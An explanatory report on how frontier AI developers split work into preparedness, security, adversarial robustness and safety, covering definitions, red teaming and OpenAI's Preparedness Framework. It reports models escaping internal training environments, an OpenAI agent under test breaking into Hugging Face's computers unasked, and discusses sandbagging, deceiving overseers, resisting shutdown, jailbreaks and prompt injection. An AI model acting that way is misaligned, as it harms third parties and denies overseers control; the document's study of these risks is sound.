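# Security, preparedness, adversarial robustness and safety as separate workstreams at frontier AI developers

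## The kinds of safety work at a frontier developer

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. All of them employ people to prevent the harm their models could do, and they divide this work into four workstreams, usually called preparedness, security, adversarial robustness and safety. Preparedness staff measure whether a new model could help somebody make a weapon. Security staff guard the computers that hold the model. Adversarial robustness staff attack the model's safeguards to find holes before a hostile user does. Safety staff decide how the model should behave, train it to match, and police how people use it. This is the narrow sense of "safety". People in the field argue over the word's meaning and often use it for all four workstreams.

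### From training to public release

OpenAI's 2023 announcement *Frontier risk and preparedness* uses "frontier" for models more capable than any that existed at the time, so the models the term covers change with each generation. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. Weights can be copied like any other data, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the safeguards the developer had put around it.

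OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review between stages. During research, staff train and test the model in sandboxes, computing environments that restrict what it can reach. OpenAI now holds that frontier training should run with no live internet access, and it puts virtual machines and a network perimeter around the sandboxes in case a sandbox fails. Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for practical work, and external deployment makes it available to customers.

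OpenAI relies on different protections during training and after release. During training, nobody yet knows how far to trust the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developer and user intend, so the company depends mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. A released coding agent running on a customer's own computer can access far more. By then, the company depends much more on the model's own behavior and on controls in the product.

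The middle stage is the least visible to outsiders, and harm can start there or earlier. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the public model's guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. The two OpenAI incidents behind that article, both disclosed in July 2026, involved models that had never been available to the public, so safety work that began at release would have come too late for either.

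### The four workstreams

Preparedness staff try to find out early how much severe harm a model could enable. They test for dangerous capabilities, forecast when the next ones will arrive and work out which safeguards each level of capability requires. The term "preparedness" is OpenAI's, though other developers do the same work under other names. The work mainly produces findings, and finding that a model can provide dangerous information about pathogens does not itself make the model less dangerous.

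Security staff protect the weights, code, data and machines from theft and tampering. Much of this is ordinary corporate security, though the weights are unusually valuable. Anthropic's running record of its Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) lists measures it planned in October 2024, including approval by several people before anyone accesses the weights, a programme against disloyal insiders, and fake model weights as bait for intruders. Security also covers containment, which limits what a model can reach during training or testing in case the model itself acts as an intruder.

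Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to comply with a dangerous request it might otherwise decline, for example by wrapping the request in a clever story. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the interests of the person it is working for. Robustness staff look for these failures, then repair the safeguard or add another behind it.

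Safety staff, in the narrow sense, decide what the safeguards are for. They write the rules for the model's behaviour and train the model to follow them. They also study misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims or takes actions that nobody intended. In addition, they write the usage policy and ban accounts that break it.

The public record of this division dates from autumn 2023. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, and by the October 2024 version it had separate standards for security and deployment. On October 26, in *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*, OpenAI (2023) announced a dedicated Preparedness team alongside its existing Safety Systems and Superalignment teams. In its first framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 18, OpenAI (2023) told the Preparedness team to call on Safety Systems, Security and Superalignment for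 safeguards, and left the Security team to assess the protections against theft. The framework did not list a robustness team, and the companies have rearranged their teams several times since.

In a December talk, *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023), the first head of Preparedness, placed the company's teams along a spectrum. Safety Systems, at one end, worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems. Superalignment, at the other, worried about bad AIs doing bad things to people. Preparedness, between them, dealt with bad people doing bad things with AI. The spectrum leaves out security, and two of its three teams deal with bad people, so the source of the harm isn't enough to tell the teams apart. It also helps to ask what the work protects.

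| Workstream | Where the harm mostly starts | What the work protects |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | A user with bad intent; for some risks, the model itself | The public |
| Security | An outside attacker or a disloyal employee; in containment, the model | The developer's weights, code, data and infrastructure |
| Adversarial robustness | A user with a jailbreak, or an outsider who plants a prompt injection | The model's behaviour under attack |
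| Safety (narrow sense) | The model itself, an accident, or a user who breaks the rules | The model's behaviour in ordinary use |

An accident here means harm without an attacker or a scheming model, as when an agent misreads a vague instruction and deletes the wrong folder. The table is a rough guide, since the model is a source of harm in three of the four rows, and a leak of weights would endanger the public as well as the company. Developers don't always sort the work this way. In August 2026, OpenAI grouped its safeguards by function into monitoring, alignment and security, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Monitoring has no row in the table because all four kinds of work use it. The same logs can reveal a thief, a jailbreaker or a model that has strayed from its task.

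### Threat models, red teaming and the published documents

A threat model describes who could cause a particular harm, by what steps, and with what help. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model crosses the lower threshold for biology if it gives a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. "Severe harm" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These details determine what is worth testing. If the feared attacker is a novice, a model's high score on an expert's exam is weak evidence that it crosses the threshold, and testers need to know whether it can help fix a failed laboratory procedure. Security staff also write threat models, about thieves and insiders.

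Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had outside experts put the same weapons-related questions to the model and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 cut the research time, in some cases by several hours, but OpenAI concluded that access to the model was not enough on its own to produce a weapon. OpenAI reported for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it brought in more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, for GPT-4o in 2024. They tested successive snapshots of the model over several months. Different teams use red teaming for different purposes. Preparedness staff use it to learn what a model can do, robustness staff to test whether its safeguards hold, and security staff to test whether anyone can break into the company. OpenAI now also has its strongest models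 work in teams to try to break out of the company's own training environment.

Developers publish the results in two kinds of document. One is the system card, which accompanies a new AI system and describes what the developer tested and found. OpenAI had published cards for GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E 2 by the summer of 2023. Developers write these cards about their own products, and OpenAI reserves the right to redact what it discloses about tests and safeguards.

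A safety framework comes earlier and is meant to bind models that don't exist yet. It sets out which severe risks the developer tracks, which capability thresholds trigger stronger safeguards, and who decides. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds. A model at "High" could significantly amplify an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at "Critical" could open an unprecedented route, and OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development, regardless of its release plans. Frameworks change often. OpenAI (2026) added a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices fit Californian and European law. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that by August OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

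### An invented example: a model that helps novices with dangerous biology

Suppose a developer is six weeks from releasing a new model. The example is invented, but the developer follows the rules in OpenAI's 2025 framework and uses some of Anthropic's planned safeguards.

Preparedness staff get the first sign of danger when the model's score on their automated tests passes a warning level the company chose in advance. The tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from the idea to the release. Because an automated score is only a proxy, the staff then commission slower work, including a laboratory study with beginners and a review of the model's answers by biologists. For this they need the safety staff to provide a version of the model that rarely refuses, since they can't learn what the model knows from a refusal. That version is more dangerous than anything the company plans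 to sell, so they have to ask security staff where they can run it.

Under the framework, work on safeguards starts once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding that it has.

Security staff have the tightest deadline because their controls apply while the model is still in development, whereas safeguards against misuse are required only at external release. They reduce the number of people who can reach the weights, require a second person to approve access, and monitor the logs for copying. This slows everyone's work. Security staff most need early warning from the preparedness team. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2023 framework that hardening security takes lead time, and Madry said in his talk that a model becomes more attractive to steal if it turns out to have new capabilities. Security staff also need every other team to disclose its copies of the model, especially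 the one that doesn't refuse requests.

Meanwhile, the safety staff have to decide which biology questions the model should answer. Students and vaccine researchers ask questions that look a lot like an attacker's, and a model that refused them all would be useless to people with good reasons to ask. So the safety staff ask the preparedness team for the details behind the score, including which steps stop a beginner and which of those the model helps him get past. They can then write a rule narrow enough to keep the model useful to legitimate users, and train the model to refuse the questions it covers or to answer without the risky part. They also set up separate access for laboratories that prove who they are, and staff the team that will review suspicious accounts and ban some of them.

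The robustness staff then try to get past the model's refusals. They rephrase forbidden questions as fiction, translate them, or split them into harmless-looking pieces. Someone will eventually succeed, so the useful measure is how much skill and time each jailbreak takes. The robustness staff also build further layers of defence behind the refusals. Anthropic's plan of October 2024 had four: controls on who gets which version, classifiers that score questions and answers in real time, slower monitoring afterwards, and a rapid response to each newly found jailbreak. A classifier is a smaller program trained to recognise dangerous text, and nobody can train one until the safety staff have defined precisely what counts as dangerous. The robustness staff also need the biologists, because a jailbroken answer can look alarming but contain errors that would make the attacker's project fail, and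 a computer scientist is unlikely to notice them.

The results go into two reports. The Capabilities Report holds the test results and anything that affects how to read them. The Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could still happen, matches each with a safeguard or security control, and estimates the residual risk with all of them in place. Robustness testing matters more to these reports than it did in 2023, when OpenAI planned to rerun its capability tests on the model with safeguards on and use the lower score as the measure of success. By 2025 it called that approach flawed and wanted separate evidence on each safeguard. An advisory group of senior staff reads both reports. In this case, the group finds the classifiers too easy to fool and recommends releasing the model to vetted customers first.

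The work is hard to divide because a failure in one workstream can undo good work in another. If someone steals the weights, they can run the model outside the company's servers, where its classifiers and account bans don't apply, and train away the refusals. If a jailbreak works, a user can get harmful output however well the company guarded the weights. And if the preparedness team had underestimated the model's risks in the first week, the other teams would not have started their work on it.

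The list of duties is longer when the dangerous skill is hacking, because for that threshold OpenAI also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Astra, an unreleased model, performed so well in tests that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened the protection of the weights, restricted the model's network access and planned tests by government agencies and independent safety organisations. It also paused any Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements. Later that month, Help Net Security found, engineers had yet to move a significant number of those workloads to upgraded environments, and OpenAI was giving priority to safety and alignment research.

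## What "safety" means, and how it differs from security

Almost everyone in the field would call OpenAI's tighter protection of Astra's weights "security" and its alignment research "safety". But they would give different reasons, which lead to different answers in harder cases. Some people distinguish the two by whether anybody meant to do harm, others by what needs protecting, and some use "safety" to cover both.

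The confusion between safety and security predates chatbots. Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, warned that the meanings of both words vary with context, which causes trouble when several engineering disciplines have to protect the same infrastructure. The problem is worse in Chinese, where the single word *anquan* covers both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes keeping *anquan* for safety and using *anbao* for security.

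### Sorting by intent

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two by intent. It defines safety as the ability of an AI system to "avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. Security is the system's ability to "remain resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations". A security problem requires a valuable asset, an adversary who wants it, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. As in ordinary computer security, the aims are to protect secrets, prevent tampering and keep the system running.

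Their argument for drawing the line there comes to roughly this:

1. Engineers in other fields already use "safety" for protection from unintended harm and "security" for protection from deliberate harm.
2. Accidents and attackers behave differently.
3. Because they behave differently, they call for different tools and expertise.
4. People who blur the two words end up with the wrong tools, budgets or laws for the threat they face.
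5. So safety and security should divide at intent.

The claim that accidents and attackers behave differently has the best support. Lin and colleagues illustrate it with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice adds a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes and compares. The checksum catches noise but doesn't stop Eve, an attacker who can change the message and compute a new checksum. To detect Eve's changes, Alice and Bob need a code computed with a secret key that only they hold. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with probabilities. Accident rates are fairly stable, so engineers can estimate them from past data. But a fault that would occur by chance once in a million uses can occur every time once an attacker knows how to trigger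 it, so security engineers plan for the worst case.

Safety and security sometimes use the same tools. A rule that stops an AI agent from deleting files protects its owner both from a mistake and from an attacker who has hijacked the agent. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) ties the label "safety" or "security" to the source of the risk, but doesn't sort requirements that way because the sources overlap so often. Even *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey that adopts Lin's definitions, organises its material by shared defences instead.

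Older fields only partly support distinguishing safety from security by intent. Nuclear negotiators did distinguish safety (accidents) from security (malicious acts), as Qi and colleagues note. But engineers who work on dangerous machines often define safety without mentioning intent.

Blurring the two terms does cause problems. A US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on securing them against adversaries, so a researcher with a new defence against jailbreaks would presumably have needed other funding. Qi and colleagues also imagine academics who call for "AI safety" laws and mean to include security, while policymakers read the term narrowly and leave security out. Any shared definition would prevent these mix-ups, so they are good reasons to agree on a definition but not on this one in particular. The argument does establish that a developer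 should ask whether there is an adversary before choosing a defence.

### Sorting by what needs protecting

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) takes its definitions from system safety engineering. It defines safety work as trying to stop a system from affecting its environment "in an undesirable or harmful way", usually to protect lives, nature or property. Security, conversely, keeps the environment from harming the system. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* credits this short version of the distinction to Bloomfield and Rushby, who used it in an analysis of AI safety frameworks.

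Khlaaf counts harmful conditions as well as hostile people as threats to a system, so a flood in a data centre would be a security problem. The flood fits neither of Lin's definitions, because it involves no attack on the system and the system did not harm anyone.

The two approaches agree on familiar cases. Under both, a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian in a downpour is a safety failure, and a burglar stealing model weights is a security failure. They disagree when someone deliberately uses a working system to hurt a third person. Lin and colleagues would usually call that a security issue because of the intent, while under Khlaaf's definition it is a safety issue because the harm occurs outside the system.

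Qi and colleagues keep both questions and treat them as steps in a sequence in which an attacker breaks something in the system and the system then injures somebody. In *Security-First AI*, Tallam (2025) concludes from such sequences that security should come first, since an attacker can manipulate even a well-aligned model. Alignment flaws can also weaken security. Lin and colleagues point out that one such flaw, excessive trust, makes a model easier to hijack with a prompt injection.

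The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "safety" in its broadest sense. As Lin and colleagues quote it, safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", while security is narrower and means resisting technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks. Lin and colleagues trace the broad use to the field's early years, when researchers worried mainly about a future superintelligence and "safety" meant protecting humanity from it. Some security writers instead treat AI safety as part of AI security. The broad use works well in the name of a report or department, but it gives little help in deciding who should handle a problem, because nearly every problem counts as safety.

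### Four hard cases

| Case | By intent | By what needs protecting | Broad use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user jailbreaks a model to plan a crime | Security | Security for the broken safeguard, safety for the victims | Safety |
| Somebody poisons the training data | Security | Security at first, safety once the model misleads a user | Safety, with the tampering itself under security |
| An employee copies the weights | Security | Security | Security, and safety if somebody misuses the copy |
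| A model attacks a computer system unasked | Safety | Safety for its developer, security for the victim | Safety |

The intent criterion is harder to apply when a user gets a model's help with a crime simply by asking than when he uses a jailbreak. His intent is just as bad and the harm is the same, but he has not bypassed any safeguard. Lin and colleagues list deliberate misuse of a chatbot under security and the avoidance of harmful instructions under safety, so this case falls under both. Qi and colleagues admit that users who provoke chatbots for fun also fall in a grey area, and give the failure of Microsoft's chatbot Tay as an example.

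A jailbreak can be treated as a danger to the public or as a failure of the system, and separating the two helps settle a dispute. Critics have said that jailbreaks hardly matter because the bomb-making instructions they extract are naive, which is an argument about danger to the public. Qi and colleagues answer that the guardrail is a critical part of the system, and that its failure matters whatever the model knows today, since later models will know more. Their answer is stronger than it was in 2024 because OpenAI now cannot rule out that a model has reached its highest threshold for hacking.

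The intent criterion is hard to apply to poisoned data because the developer may never learn whether false medical claims in a training set came from a saboteur or a carelessly written web page. The engineer who finds them removes them and retrains the model either way. Asking what needs protecting works better here, because she can see that the system is damaged without knowing the motive. But the label then changes as the event unfolds. The corrupted model is at first only a security problem, and becomes a safety problem too when a doctor relies on its diagnosis.

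Lin and colleagues count malicious insiders among the adversaries, so their account of security covers an employee who sells the weights. An employee who copies the weights to a laptop to finish some work at home fits less easily, because he means no harm, though a thief could take that copy as easily as any other. Security staff would block both employees with the same access rules. The protection criterion handles the two cases better, provided that "environment" includes the company's own people. Qi and colleagues describe security as defence against malicious external actors, which excludes both employees.

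The intent criterion works worst for attacks that nobody asked an AI to make. According to CNA, an OpenAI agent under test broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to reach its goal. No person intended the attack, and Lin and colleagues place misaligned objectives under safety, so the criterion makes this a safety problem. Yet they separated the two fields because defending against a deliberate adversary requires security's tools. An agent that looks for a weak point and tries another when it fails requires the same tools, both at the developer that has to contain it and at the organisation it attacks. Counting the model as an adversary could rescue the criterion, but then somebody would have to decide whether software has intentions before deciding which field is responsible for the defence.

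If we sort incidents by what needs protecting, an agent's attack is a safety problem for the developer, whose system has harmed its environment, and a security problem for the victim, whose environment has harmed its system. If the agent attacks its own developer's network, the developer has both problems.

### Cisco's definitions and the UK institute's new name

The network equipment company Cisco offered its customers definitions of both terms in December 2025. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as "ensuring AI accountability" and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use and attacks on their availability and integrity. It defines AI safety as helping to ensure that systems "behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values".

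Most of the security definition concerns what needs protecting, while the safety definition describes good conduct and doesn't mention harm. "Accountability" is the unusual addition. Chang and colleagues want people to stay answerable for agents that act with little supervision, which requires the agents' actions to be transparent, auditable and controllable. Transparency therefore belongs to both fields, and a model that attacks a computer unasked violates both definitions. A month earlier, NVIDIA's *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) had put misuse under security, and bias, false statements and harmful content under safety.

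The British government used "security" in yet another sense, to mean the security of the country and its citizens. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests frontier models, the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In most of these, someone uses the model to harm the public, so Khlaaf's definition would make them safety risks.

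The government was not sorting risks by intent either. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) cited the International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come from the models themselves, and said the country must not ignore these risks.

The renaming most clearly affected the milder harms. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which Kyle assigned to other programmes in his department. eWeek contrasted this with the institute's launch in 2023, when it planned to explore all the risks, including social harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, was worried about the change. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) similarly warned that a narrow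 definition might leave out ethical concerns. Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". That could be true only if the institute had done little on bias before, as its chair, Ian Hogarth, roughly implied when he said that it had focused on security from the start.

### Safety in the narrow sense as daily work

At a frontier developer, the safety staff in the narrow sense do most of the work on biased answers and bad medical advice. Much of that work begins with writing down how the model should behave.

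OpenAI has published its rules for model behavior, called the Model Spec, since 2024. They describe the model it wants, usually the one it expects to have within three months, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Anyone at the company can propose a change, and dozens of employees have written parts of the text. Users cannot override the hard rules, such as the one against helping with a bomb, but they can change the defaults. For example, the model normally avoids abuse but will roast a user who asks for it. The Model Spec includes short examples to show how the rules apply. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should provide the plan, and lecturing the user on the ethics of tobacco would violate the rules.

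On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reported that the company also removed most of its detailed guidance on style and added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. Other changes bear on attacks that nobody asked the model to carry out. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, describes a new top-level rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless told otherwise, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. OpenAI also moved the general principle of controlling side effects from the top level to one that a user can explicitly override.

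The revision also changed the Spec's list of where risks come from. The old list had misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one has manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. OpenAI's main document on model behaviour therefore now has a separate category for attacks by third parties, which Lin and colleagues would assign to security. But it also puts models with bad goals in the same category as models that make mistakes. thezvi would rather keep these separate, and he has a point, because better error-checking may prevent mistakes but do nothing about bad goals.

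Anthropic guides its model Claude with a document it calls a constitution. thezvi writes that OpenAI's Model Spec sets rules of action while the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and that the October revision widened the gap. Outsiders can check a rule more easily than a virtue, but nobody can write a rule for every situation. OpenAI defends written rules by arguing that telling a model only to be "helpful and safe" would give the public nothing to debate and leave every hard decision to the model. It concedes that more autonomous systems will also need skills and dispositions that rules can't fully capture.

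Khlaaf would object to calling any of this safety. In her terms, an instruction to act on human values is a system requirement, which states what the system is for. A system can meet its requirements and still hurt people. In her example, the system requirement for a self-driving car is that it gets into the correct lane for a turn. The safety requirement is that it doesn't cross the lane boundary if this would force another driver to brake, accelerate or swerve beyond a set limit. Much of the Spec consists of system requirements, as the tobacco example shows, although the hard rules set limits on harm. OpenAI says that safety takes much more than model behaviour.

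The rules have no effect until developers train the model to follow them. Qi and colleagues name the two standard methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. In their view, both methods reduce accidental harm, but jailbreaks easily bypass them. OpenAI lists further reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training can lag behind a revision or accidentally teach the wrong thing, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong ones elsewhere.

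In March 2026 OpenAI tested how often its models comply with the Spec, using scenarios drawn from the whole document. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%, so even the newer models failed to comply in more than one response in ten. OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test, and a little of the improvement comes from judging older models by newer rules.

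Usage policy governs what customers may do with the product, rather than how the model behaves, and enforcement staff act on breaches. Staff can catch misuse that a model can't, because the model rarely has information about who the user is or what they will do with an answer. For example, a single request for a polite email about an overdue payment is harmless. If one account requests four hundred of them, each in the name of a different bank, it looks like fraud, and a reviewer who can see the whole account can suspend it.

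Children and distressed users need a different kind of protection. The Spec has a separate set of principles for users under 18, and Infobae reported that OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how the model should deal with teenagers. An adult who tells a chatbot that he can't go on is neither attacking the system nor misusing it. A flat refusal, the standard response to someone who asks how to build a bomb, could make things worse for him. Staff have to decide what a good reply contains, when it should point him to a crisis line or a person he trusts, and how to test whether the model still gives that reply after two hours of conversation.

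### Why safety frameworks leave much of this out

"Severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, far above the harm done by a fraud ring or by giving a teenager dangerous advice about dieting.

Size is only part of the explanation. The framework's thresholds depend on what a new model enables people to do, and many everyday harms need no new capability. An old, less capable chatbot can flatter a user who is losing touch with reality. The danger may grow with the number of users or the warmth of the model's tone, and a test of biological knowledge measures neither. Small harms across a huge number of users could add up to more injury than the framework's figure, but the framework is organised around dangerous capabilities and has no obvious place to count them.

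The remedies differ too. Under a framework for catastrophic risks, a developer can hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards are adequate. That wouldn't work for rudeness or poor advice, because every model produces some of both. Safety staff try to reduce these problems, and they have to weigh the protection that refusals give some people against the annoyance or harm they cause others. Safety staff also have motives that aren't needed to justify a framework for catastrophes. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals, and a single death can be enough for a lawsuit.

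Some of the work counts at both levels. The Spec includes a hard rule against helping with a bomb, and training on that rule produces refusals that are also one of the safeguards against severe misuse. Work on side effects counts at both levels too. Training an agent to check before it deletes a customer's folder is ordinary product work, but checking matters much more when the agent can break into other people's computers.

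## Preparedness: measuring dangerous capabilities and setting thresholds

A company that builds its framework around dangerous capabilities must first decide which ones to include. In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI sets five criteria. A capability has to meet all of them to become a "Tracked Category":

1. Plausible: a causal path leads from the capability to severe harm.
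2. Measurable: staff can build or borrow tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm is large enough to meet the framework's definition of severe harm.
4. Net new: the same kind of attacker could not have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: the harm arrives at once, or nobody has a feasible way to prevent it once the process has begun.

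The three capabilities that pass are biological and chemical work, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. AI self-improvement means speeding up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable.

OpenAI's 2023 list included persuasion, with the Critical level set at a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Version 2 drops persuasion for not meeting the criteria, but OpenAI doesn't say which one it fails. The fifth seems most likely, since a propaganda campaign takes time and other people can answer it. The company now deals with persuasion through the Model Spec, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. Because of regulation, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has since brought back part of the subject, covering "harmful manipulation" alongside weapons,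 hacking and loss of control.

The second criterion is the most awkward, because a danger can be real before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI puts five such capabilities on a separate list of Research Categories, for which it studies the threats and tries to develop tests. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as an entire cyberattack, without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Nuclear and radiological weapons are on the list partly because OpenAI can't fully study them outside a classified setting. The last two, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, could undermine the framework itself. A model that sandbags performs worse in a test than it would in real use, and a model that undermines safeguards might deceive its overseers or plant a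 vulnerability in the safeguards' code.

### What High and Critical mean

Each Tracked Category has its own High and Critical thresholds. In biology, the High threshold concerns the novice described earlier. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the most dangerous agents on the US government's list, such as smallpox. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the full engineering cycle for a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement.

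In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by finding and exploiting practically important vulnerabilities automatically. It reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can develop working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't yet know about) for many hardened critical systems. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

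The zero-day condition became easier to meet in 2025. OpenAI had originally required exploits "across all software projects", which no finite set of tests could demonstrate. The new wording requires exploits in "many" systems, and OpenAI applied it to Astra sixteen months later.

OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement is a model that helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them an excellent mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. The Critical threshold is met by either an AI agent that surpasses human research scientists or a generational improvement, such as the step from the o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second criterion a lagging indicator. By the time anyone could confirm it, the company would already have had to oversee months of model development at five times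 the 2024 pace.

These definitions compare a new model with the tools available in a fixed year, such as 2021, so the gains from successive models add up. If testers instead compared it with last year's chatbot, each model might give a novice only a little more help, and the industry could pass the danger point without any single model crossing a threshold.

### From a test score to a finding

OpenAI calls automated tests like those in the earlier biology example "scalable evaluations", and the slower studies that check them "deep dives". The automated tests use few enough resources to run on every model the framework covers. The company came to rely more on automation because advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training, so it releases them more often and can't commission a laboratory study for every update.

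OpenAI's framework requires testing for only some updates. It covers each frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and AI agents that substantially advance the state of the art, even if only employees will use them. It also covers existing models whose circumstances change. For example, if OpenAI let customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own data), they could train away its refusals, and the earlier test results might no longer apply. Smaller copies of a model that has already passed ordinarily need no new measures unless staff have reason to suspect a jump in ability.

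Testers try to get as much out of the model as the attackers they are worried about could. They use its strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). If the company planned to release the weights, testers would also have to fine-tune the model, since an attacker could too.

OpenAI calls the warning levels on the automated tests "indicative thresholds". Its advisory group reads the Capabilities Report and can decide that the model has crossed the capability threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for a deep dive. The group can also decide that a model hasn't crossed the threshold from automated scores alone. This saves a lot of time with weak models, but it means that the group can end an inquiry on the basis of a poor automated test before anyone runs a better one.

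### How a threshold creates work for other staff

A finding of High requires other staff to have protections ready, and the requirements vary by category. Appendix C of the framework sorts the protections into three families, and the last row of the table gives examples of each.

| Finding | Security controls | Safeguards against malicious users | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
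| High in biology and chemistry | Required | Required before external release | Not listed |
| High in cybersecurity | Required | Required for external release | Required for large-scale internal use |
| High in self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |
| Critical in any category | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | Same | Same |
| Contents of the family | Limits on access, layered defences, audits | Robustness, usage monitoring, trust-based access | Limited autonomy, alignment, oversight, restricted system design |

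Under this table, every High threshold requires work from security staff. The thresholds for biology and hacking also require work from robustness staff and the people who police use, but only the hacking threshold requires work from alignment staff. OpenAI says it treats hacking differently because a model that can act alone and break through sandboxes or monitoring could leave the company unable to track all the other risks.

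Staff have to provide evidence that safeguards against malicious users work. They might claim that users can't extract dangerous help, that monitors will catch offenders before they do too much harm, or that the people with access are trustworthy. Each claim needs its own measurement. For monitoring, staff could measure how long it takes to fix a newly found jailbreak, or have red-teamers open accounts and count how many go undetected.

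OpenAI lists five possible claims about the risk from a misaligned model. The simplest is that the model can't carry out the harm alone. The preparedness staff would supply the evidence for this themselves, because it requires only a capability test and no safeguard. The others are that the model applies human values in unfamiliar situations, that it follows even vague instructions reliably, that overseers would detect and stop a harmful action, and that the system gives the model no means of carrying one out. Testers can check oversight by training an agent to be as hostile as possible and seeing whether the monitors catch it. They can check the restrictions with "canary" tests, in which the model tries to break an easier version of the company's controls. If it succeeds, staff have a warning before the real controls fail.

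Self-improvement has the weakest required safeguards. The security controls exist because a thief could use a stolen model to accelerate his own research. But a model that does a research engineer's job would presumably also write code for training its successors, and a High rating in this category alone doesn't require any safeguard against misalignment. OpenAI partly fills this gap under long-range autonomy, one of its Research Categories. There it lists, but only as a "potential response", a report on misalignment safeguards for any model rated High or Critical in any category.

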